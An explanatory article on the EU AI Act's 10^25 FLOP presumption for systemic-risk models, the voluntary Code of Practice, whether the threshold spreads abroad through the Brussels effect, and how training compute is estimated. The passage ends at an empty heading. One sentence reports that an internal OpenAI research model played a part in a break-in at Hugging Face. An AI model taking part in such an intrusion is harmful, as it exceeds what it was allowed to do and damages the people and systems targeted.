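# Does the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold spread worldwide through its AI Code of Practice?

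## What are the 10^25 FLOP line and the Code of Practice?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications, and are stricter for riskier uses. A separate chapter covers the large models that many of those products run on. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and the company behind it takes on extra safety duties. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies a ready-made way to meet those duties.

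Most developers of the largest models are American or Chinese, so the EU threshold matters outside Europe. If these companies follow the EU rules to sell in the EU and then work the same way everywhere else, the threshold could become a world standard without a treaty. But the threshold, the duties attached to it and company practice can spread separately. For example, a foreign parliament can copy the threshold and attach milder duties to it, or a company can run EU-style safety tests on all its models regardless of the threshold.

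### Basic terms

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is an arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training a model means adjusting its internal values, called parameters, using a very large body of data. The total number of operations this takes is the training compute. 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. Hardware performing a billion billion operations per second would take about 116 days to do that many.

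The *Article 51* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do many distinct tasks and fits into a variety of downstream products. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are examples. A model becomes an AI system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses a rule of thumb that treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This figure, a hundredth of the 10^25 line, comes from non-binding guidelines and allows exceptions in both directions, whereas the 10^25 figure is in the law itself.

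The provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts another firm's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

An early question-and-answer document from the European Commission describes systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The formal definition, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, covers only risks specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", but the harm may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The term is easy to confuse with "high-risk", which the AI Act applies to certain uses of AI systems (e.g. scoring exams or screening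 job applicants), regardless of training compute.

### How the presumption works

A general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk category in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Either it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such a model. The Commission understands high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Proving this for each model would take benchmarks, testing and probably a good deal of argument, so the law uses training compute as a shortcut. Once a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, and it is up to the provider to argue otherwise.

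According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the condition or is known to be going to meet it. A developer that has planned a very large training run may therefore have to report before the run is over. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands.

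A provider's extra duties continue while the European Commission considers its arguments against them. The Commission explains that if it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A provider that stops complying while it waits therefore takes a considerable risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria listed on Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count, according to the European Commission. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment only after six months and only with new reasons. The Commission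 must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current.

So 10^25 FLOP triggers a presumption, and a model's legal status can differ from what the number alone suggests. A government that adopts 10^25 as a hard cut-off, with no rebuttal and no power of designation, has copied the EU's figure without its mechanism.

### Has the number changed?

Lawmakers never meant the figure to be permanent. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes an "initial threshold". The recital, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, calls for adjustments over time as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under a power already in the law, without reopening the law itself.

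Pressure to use that power began before the duties applied. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the regulatory news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and the Commission planned to brief member states that September. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note in February 2026 made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although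 tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months. The European Commission's undated fact page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review".

None of this is a proposal to change the threshold. In late November 2026, the Commission's site still showed 10^25 in a version of the Act that included that summer's amendments, and no draft delegated act to replace the figure was publicly known at the start of December. Still, the review makes 10^25 awkward for other countries to copy, because a foreign law that wrote in the number would not change automatically if the EU raised it.

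### What providers have to do

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. The lower tier applies to every provider and appears on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested and how it performed in evaluations, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
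- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have reserved their works from text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. Providers lose this exemption when an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run, enters the systemic-risk category.

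Article 55 adds the upper tier of obligations, which applies to providers of systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission's outline, they must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

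These duties are open-ended. Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or what level of risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice provides much of the missing detail about how companies can comply in practice.

### Why the rules reach foreign companies

Coverage depends on whether a provider places a model on the EU market, regardless of where the company has its headquarters or where it trained the model. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission interprets this broadly, counting access through an API, downloads, cloud services and integration into an application. It also counts a model that a company uses only internally, if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

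A provider established outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before putting the model on the market. This gives the AI Office someone in the EU to deal with when the provider is based in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Open-source providers are exempt from this requirement too, unless their model has systemic risk.

By the same test, a company that keeps a model off the EU market has no duties under these articles for that model, however much compute went into it. *Recital 97* explains that the definition also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release, although the duties apply if such a model later goes on the market. The AI Act therefore applies widely, but it gives the EU no general authority over AI development elsewhere. Any effect on what a company does for customers in India or Brazil has to come from the company's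 own choices or from another government.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code in a process open to companies, academics and civil society. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter offers practical steps for the copyright policy. Both help providers meet their Article 53 duties, so they concern all providers. The Safety and Security chapter describes practices for managing systemic risks under Article 55 and is relevant only to the small number of companies with systemic-risk models.

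Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers may join at any time and opt out of individual chapters, and the European Commission says they may also withdraw at any time. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years. A revised text does not automatically bind existing signatories, whom the Office will invite to sign the new version.

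Signatories gain a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. A provider that does not sign has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. *Article 55*(2) contains the same arrangement for the systemic-risk duties.

The Code is weaker in law than a harmonised standard, which is a technical specification from one of the EU's recognised standards bodies. Unlike the Code, such a standard gives companies that follow it a presumption that they comply with the law, to the extent that it covers their duties. The difference has mattered little in practice so far, because there is no standard for general-purpose models and the Code is filling the gap for now. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for these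 models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that its author has since updated.

The Code and the threshold are legally separate. Article 51 sets the 10^25 line, Articles 53 and 55 set the duties, and all of them bind providers whether or not they sign the Code. A company that declines to sign is rejecting only one method of proving compliance. Likewise, a long list of signatures is not in itself evidence that companies endorse the threshold.

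### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The duties and the power to enforce them started a year apart.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | Publication of the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

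During the first year, the AI Office relied on technical discussions with providers. Since August 2026, it can also demand information and access to models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The later deadline gives providers two extra years, but only for models released in the EU before August 2025.

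The delay to the AI Act that made headlines in 2026 concerned the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed those rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. For AI inside regulated products, they now apply from 2 August 2028. The law also gave providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months to mark AI-generated content. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) dismissed the changes as more cosmetic than real and argued that they mostly gave Brussels more time.

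The Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, including the 10^25 presumption, and enforcement began on schedule. Its only amendment to the chapter on these models concerns Article 56, on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal implementing act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Lawmakers said codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need the heavier procedure. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

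## How could a compute threshold spread without a treaty?

A company that sells in many countries often finds it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make a different product for each market. The law professor Anu Bradford (2012) called this the "Brussels effect" in *The Brussels Effect*, using the name for cases where the strictest rules come from the EU. The idea builds on the older "California effect", in which manufacturers that had to meet California's strict standards applied them to all their products.

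*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the same article, distinguishes the Brussels effect from treaties, which governments negotiate, and from coercion through threats or sanctions. The Brussels effect doesn't require foreign governments to agree to anything. Companies would often prefer another rule, but they adjust because losing their European customers would cost them more than complying.

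### Bradford's five conditions

According to Bradford, a jurisdiction can set rules for global business if:

- it has a large market that foreign companies do not want to lose;
- it has regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise, resources and legal powers to enforce its rules;
- it prefers strict rules, because a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones as well;
- it regulates "inelastic" targets, meaning people or things that cannot easily move away to escape the rule;
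- the companies' products or conduct are "non-divisible", meaning that different standards for different markets would be impossible or too expensive.

How much the EU's market size matters to a company depends on how much the company sells there. An EU directive on recycling old cars changed little for American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but it affected Japanese and Korean ones. The EU also has more influence over consumer goods than over finance because consumer markets are inelastic. Consumers stay in Europe whatever the rules are, whereas investors can move their money elsewhere.

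Whether a rule becomes global depends on non-divisibility, meaning that companies cannot easily follow one rule in the EU and another elsewhere. Without it, foreign companies follow the EU rule only in Europe, even if the other conditions hold. Sometimes the obstacle to splitting is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the companies could not merge anywhere, although the US authorities had cleared the deal. In other cases splitting costs too much, which is why Dow Chemical applied the EU's chemicals rules to its entire production. But film distributors could easily sell DVDs with different region codes, and carmakers fit different technology for different emission standards. Bradford did not expect EU rules to spread for products like these.

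Data protection is the best-known digital example. Bradford described how Google had trouble isolating the data it collected in the EU and therefore adjusted its operations worldwide. The EU later adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Alex Engler noted in *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings, 2022) that many websites around the world now ask all visitors for consent to process their data, because a single process is simpler than a separate one for Europeans. The EU could also punish violations. Regulators had imposed more than 2,500 fines totalling €6 billion by 2026, according to the Washington think tank CEPA.

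Foreign governments also followed the GDPR's example. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, cites California's 2018 privacy act and Brazil's 2020 data protection law. However, the GDPR gave governments an extra incentive to copy it, because personal data can flow freely from the EU to countries whose protection the EU considers adequate. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models offers no such incentive.

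### Does a compute threshold meet the conditions?

The EU market is large enough to matter to most leading developers. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) puts the EU's share of worldwide AI spending at 5 to 20%. But by Bradford's reasoning, the EU's influence over a company depends on how much of its own business the company would lose. An American developer with millions of European subscribers would lose a lot, while one that earns nearly all its revenue in China would lose little. Europe would also suffer if a large American supplier left. The Spanish research institute Funcas (2026) noted that the EU depends far more on US digital services than the US does on European ones, so a threat to shut a major developer out of the market is less convincing than the same threat to a toy maker.

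The EU starts from a good position on regulatory capacity. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, noted that the EU had hired AI specialists and could draw on decades of experience with product safety law. But its power to fine providers of general-purpose models dates only from August 2026, so it has no enforcement record comparable to the GDPR's.

Strictness is less certain, and it has to be judged separately for the threshold and the duties. A lower threshold is stricter because it covers more models, so 10^25 will no longer be the strictest number if the EU raises its figure, as the current review could lead it to do, or if another large market sets a lower one. The duties could still be the strictest in the world. In February 2024, Almada and Radu listed the rules for systemic-risk models as one of the few parts of the AI Act that were more demanding than other countries'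 practice. Bradford expected that when different countries are strictest on different points, companies that cannot split their products would follow a combination stricter than any single law.

Strict rules also depend on continuing political support. When the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that the proposal did not go far enough. According to CEPA, he made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs conditional on further digital reforms. The French think tank Ifri (2026) warned that any retreat would damage the EU's credibility. The rules for general-purpose models have survived so far, but a company deciding whether to rebuild its processes around them has to consider whether they will last.

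The target is fairly inelastic, because the duties depend on where a provider offers its model, and European users stay where they are. Almada and Radu added that a provider can more easily argue its way out of the "high-risk" category than the systemic-risk category. A developer can still change how much compute it uses or stay out of the European market.

### What can a company confine to Europe?

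Developers normally train a large model once and sell access to it worldwide, and a second training run just for Europe would be extremely wasteful. Duties that require a different model are therefore likely to be non-divisible, but many of the duties the law attaches to the finished model do not require one.

Siegmann and Anderljung analysed this choice as a comparison of costs. A company can't recover what it has already spent on complying in the EU, so it has a reason to apply the EU standard everywhere if the additional cost of doing so is lower than the cost of maintaining two versions. That additional cost includes any customers lost because the product has become slower or less useful.

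The cost of offering two versions depends mainly on how early in development they have to separate. Siegmann and Anderljung called an early separation "early forking". Different training data may require two separate models, while a different user interface requires very little extra work. Tesla, for example, used a software update to limit its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Companies also have to identify which customers are in the EU, but the two researchers expected that checking the user's internet address or app store would be cheap and usually sufficient.

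Applied to the main duties for systemic-risk models, the same reasoning gives mixed results:

| Measure | Can a company limit it to the EU? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous capabilities | Hardly | The results concern the same model that customers use elsewhere |
| Protecting the parameters from theft | Hardly | A copy stolen from a server in Texas works just as well as one stolen in Ireland |
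| Safety training that changes the parameters | At a cost | The company has to test and maintain a second version |
| Filters on requests and answers | Often | The company can switch them on or off by the user's location |
| Documents and incident reports for the AI Office | Yes | No other authority has to receive them |
| Release date | Yes | The company can open access in one region before another |

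Safety practices can spread to a country without the developer having to answer to a public authority there. For example, a customer in Brazil may use a model that went through every test the EU requires, while the Brazilian government receives neither the results nor the incident reports.

An EU risk assessment could also affect other markets indirectly. If a company discovers a fault while testing for the EU, an American court might later ask why it did nothing about the same fault in the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this could push companies to fix such problems worldwide, but could also encourage some to keep their European products and risk teams separate so that findings in Europe would not apply elsewhere.

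### Legal reach, company practice and foreign law

People often use "Brussels effect" for any influence the AI Act has outside Europe. This mixes up several things that need different evidence.

The simplest route is legal reach. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, objects that the Act's reach over foreign providers imposes heavy costs on American firms. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, discussed unreleased models after an internal OpenAI research model played a part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Yet a Californian company that obeys EU law for its EU business is only doing what the law requires, as is any foreign carmaker that sells cars in Germany.

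A de facto effect begins when a company applies the EU rule to customers in places where no law requires it. A de jure effect occurs when another government writes the rule, or something close to it, into its own law. Bradford considered the de facto effect more common and expected companies to adjust first, after which legislators might or might not follow.

Siegmann and Anderljung described more routes to a de jure effect, some of which do not depend on companies. A government may copy an EU law because it faces the same problem and a finished text is available. The EU may also promote its approach in international negotiations or attach conditions to trade. When the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, was drafting a convention on AI, the Commission had instructions to keep the convention compatible with the AI Act. Almada and Radu did not count this as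 a Brussels effect, because it was diplomacy and relied on a treaty.

In Bradford's account, exporters that already meet an EU standard lobby their own governments to adopt it, so that competitors who sell only at home bear the same costs. This motive is weaker for a compute threshold than for chemicals or toys, because most smaller competitors train below 10^25 FLOP and would stay exempt even if their government copied the EU law. The large developers would gain an advantage only over rivals above the threshold that do not sell in Europe. They also have reason to lobby against laws that conflict with what they already do. Engler expected Microsoft, for example, to resist foreign AI rules that would force its LinkedIn network to work differently in different countries.

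The threshold, the duties and companies' safety practices therefore tend to spread in different ways. The 10^25 FLOP threshold will spread mainly through legislation, because it is a legal test that a company doesn't need outside the EU if it tests all its leading models. Companies can voluntarily do what the duties require, but only a government can make the duties binding. Safety practices can spread through companies alone, although companies can also abandon them without breaking any law outside Europe.

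Like the Code of Practice, the EU's code on online hate speech was voluntary, and Google, Facebook and other large platforms applied it worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung used it to show that a few dominant companies can coordinate, because none falls behind its competitors if all of them accept the same costs. Only a few companies develop the largest AI models, so the Code of Practice might work the same way. But if an important competitor refuses to sign, a company that signs could fall behind.

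### What did researchers predict?

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal and had no compute threshold. They thought a de facto effect was plausible for some "foundation models", large pre-trained models that can serve as the basis for many products. The final law might regulate these models directly, or business customers might require compliance in their contracts. Developers might also want a reputation for meeting EU standards, or plan to sell products in high-risk areas themselves.

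The EU chose direct regulation, which makes the two researchers' forecast more convincing. It also closed a loophole they had noticed. A developer could have avoided the duties for high-risk systems by banning certain sensitive uses, as OpenAI's terms for GPT-3 did for uses such as credit or employment decisions. Such a ban doesn't affect the 10^25 presumption, which depends on how much compute was used to train a model. The researchers also raised the main objection to their forecast, which is that a company could afford a separate European version if adding filters or fine-tuning the model (extra training after the main run) were enough to satisfy the EU.

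In a June 2022 Brookings analysis, Engler predicted a more limited effect. Engler expected the Act to change AI worldwide when the AI was built into regulated products or international platforms. LinkedIn's algorithms, for example, are hard to separate by region because they learn from interactions between users in many countries. Software that a developer adapts to individual clients, such as a program for ranking job applicants, is much easier to separate. Engler thought developers would follow the EU rules for their European models and apply only the convenient parts elsewhere, since code is easier to change than a factory production line.

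This forecast did not cover general-purpose models. Almada and Radu argued that these were harder to divide, because only a few companies could afford to train them and most others built on the results. Small firms could not create a European version of a model they did not control, and even large ones might find a separate version too expensive to maintain. That argument is a good one for the model itself, but a chatbot is easier to separate than LinkedIn in one respect, because its users do not need to be on the same network. A developer can change the service in France without disrupting it in Canada. Engler's scepticism still seems justified for the measures around a model.

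Almada and Radu worried that if companies and governments treated compliance with the AI Act as sufficient, its spread could weaken the values it was supposed to promote. They called this the "Brussels side-effect". The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act largely on its power to regulate the single market and used the methods of product safety law. These methods treat risk as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity, which works reasonably well for a faulty machine but less well for harm to democracy or for many small acts of discrimination that add up.

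They acknowledged that the side effect seemed less likely to come through foreign legislation than through company practice, because most other countries do not have the EU's constitutional restrictions and can add laws on rights to whatever they copy. Countries with little technical expertise might still copy the Act as it is. The problem would be worse for a country that copied only the threshold, because training compute indicates how capable a model may be but not whom it might harm.

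Crum questioned the assumption that one jurisdiction sets the rules and the others adapt. The alternative is Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance", in which independent governments face the same problem and do not know which solution works best. They try different approaches, watch each other's results and copy selectively. Their laws may become more similar or remain different, and the EU learns from other governments as well as teaching them.

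According to Crum, AI fits this account better than data protection did. Legislators who wrote privacy rules for the internet could build on long-established law, whereas the risks of AI are much less clear. Companies may also want regulation because it makes customers trust their products, and a few technology giants might not dominate the AI market as they dominate the internet. The AI Act itself is largely procedural and leaves many questions open. Its compute threshold, for example, can be adjusted.

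Crum's point about market structure is weaker for models above 10^25 FLOP because, as Almada and Radu observe, few companies can pay for such training. Bradford has also remained more optimistic about European leadership. In an opinion article, Bradford (2025) described the American retreat from AI regulation as an opportunity for Europe and noted that Australia, Brazil, Canada and India were working on their own AI laws. But this work is compatible with both theories. It would support Bradford's if a series of foreign laws adopted the EU's threshold and similar duties, and Crum's if they set different thresholds and the EU revised its own in response to experience abroad. Crum wrote in August 2025 that it was too early for an empirical verdict.

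### How to tell whether the EU caused a change

A company or government may do what EU law requires for reasons unrelated to the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung note that governments may adopt similar rules independently because they face the same problem. The EU rule made a difference only if the company or government would not have done the same without it.

The order of events is a first clue to whether a government followed the EU. California passed a law in 2018 requiring some online bots to identify themselves, three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. If other countries now adopt such a requirement, they may be following California. But the order of events is not conclusive, because a bill can influence foreign legislators before it becomes law. Stronger evidence would be a definition borrowed from the EU, or official documents in which legislators explain why they followed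 it.

EU influence on companies is harder to identify. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it plausible in 2022 that some general models from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face already met many of the proposed requirements for high-risk systems. Companies also took part in developing the Code of Practice, so parts of it may describe what they were doing anyway. A signature, or a safety test that matches the Code, is therefore weak evidence of EU influence. The evidence would be stronger if a company introduced a measure after the EU required it, used it in countries with no similar law and had no obvious commercial reason to do so.

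Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reported on research into companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures. Nearly half of these companies have no legal obligation to follow it. This suggests that the Act influences companies beyond its legal reach, but a company can cite a law without changing its products.

The test can also reveal an effect that comparing dates would miss. Suppose a developer started testing its models for dangerous capabilities long before the AI Act, and competition later gives it a reason to cut back. If it keeps testing everywhere because the EU requires the tests and one process is cheaper than two, the rule is affecting its conduct outside Europe, even though the EU did not cause the testing to start.

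## How is training compute counted, and which models cross the line?

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used to train it. Both methods are simple for the developer but harder for outsiders, because the leading companies rarely publish the necessary figures.

### Estimating from the model and its data

The usual formula for a language model's training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. If the developer trains on the same data several times, D includes the tokens from every pass.

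The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations that add little to the total in a large model.

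Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, gives the same figure.

Llama 3.1 405B is a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts". They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those that the model uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters in total but only 37 billion active ones. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

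6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 therefore used about a third of the compute needed to reach the threshold. Training a dense model with 671 billion parameters on the same data would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. Architecture can thus determine whether the EU presumption applies, even when two models have the same total size and training data.

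### Estimating from the hardware

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, the share of peak speed they reached in practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. If each chip has a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and runs at 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

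Nvidia's newer H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 of these chips at 50% utilisation would reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in a little over three weeks.

An outsider may learn how many chips a company owns from its purchases or from satellite images of its data centres, but utilisation is much harder to find out. The number format also affects the total, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that switches to a less precise format can therefore reach a higher total with the same chips in the same time.

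### What does the Commission count?

Either method can give the compute of one training run, but the AI Act refers to the cumulative compute behind a model. The European Commission asks providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples for both sides:

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Safety tests and other evaluations that do not improve the model |
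| Fine-tuning and other later training | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training that went into existing parameters, if the developer merges them or starts from them | Training a "parent" model for distillation |

If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data, which is material produced by an AI model, and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. The guidelines' lists do not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives, but the general rule appears to cover it because this training directly changes the model's parameters.

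Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller model's total, so a company could use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and then distil much of its ability into a small one that stays below 10^25. Excluding that compute makes the count simpler but a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

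The Commission treats everything a provider later does with the result of one large training run, even after release, as work on the same model. Giving an improved version a new name therefore does not reset the compute count. A model released after training with 8 × 10^24 FLOP can cross the 10^25 threshold a year later through additional training.

Providers have to make their first estimate before the main training run begins. The Commission reasons that a company has to reserve its chips in advance and so knows roughly how much compute it will use. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is lower, the provider has to monitor its compute use throughout training and for as long as the model exists. The notification should state the total to two significant figures, e.g. 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain the method.

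The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used almost 1.2 × 10^25. Classification close to the threshold depends partly on the provider's judgement, although the provider must document its assumptions.

### When does a modified model get a new provider?

Many companies adapt open-weight models from Meta, DeepSeek and others instead of training their own. Under the European Commission's one-third rule, such a company becomes a provider only if its adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25.

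If a company modifying a model does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model, about as much as DeepSeek needed to train V3. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission otherwise sets the limit relative to the original model's compute, because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute in a large model than in a small one. It acknowledged that few modifications might currently exceed the limit.

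A company that exceeds the one-third limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full systemic-risk duties for its version and must notify the Commission. A modification can also push a smaller model over the 10^25 line. If a company adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, it has used more than a third of the original compute, and the total is 1.1 × 10^25.

The rule leaves the duties mainly with the few companies that train large models from scratch. A start-up in Berlin or São Paulo that fine-tunes an American model with ordinary resources does not become a provider, so it has no direct reason to learn how the EU counts compute.

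### Which models are above 10^25 and 10^26?

Epoch AI has the most detailed public list, with 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The newest entries date from mid-2025.

| Developer | Models on the list | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-4, GPT-4.5, o3 |
| Google | 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 |
| Anthropic | 5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 |
| Meta, xAI, Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu AI | 2 each | Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-3, Mistral Large, GLM-4 |
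| Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Aramco | 1 each | Nemotron-4 340B, Doubao-pro, Pangu Ultra |

American companies developed 26 of the 33 models, and Chinese companies developed four. Epoch AI named another 22 models that it could not rule out, though they were probably below the threshold.

Most of these figures are rough. Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For several of these companies' models, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores, based on how scores and compute were related in models whose training compute was known.

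They also tested this method on models whose compute they already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold. An error of this size doesn't matter much for a model at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, but it makes the method unreliable for models near the threshold.

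Only two models on the list had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and considered anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible. In its more recent overview of key findings, Epoch AI reported that the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The public evidence on the total number of models above compute thresholds in late 2026 consists mainly of forecasts. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Notable models include, for example, those that are widely cited or state of the art. The projection assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing by a factor of 4.6 each year.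 *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028.

### Anthropic's disclosure

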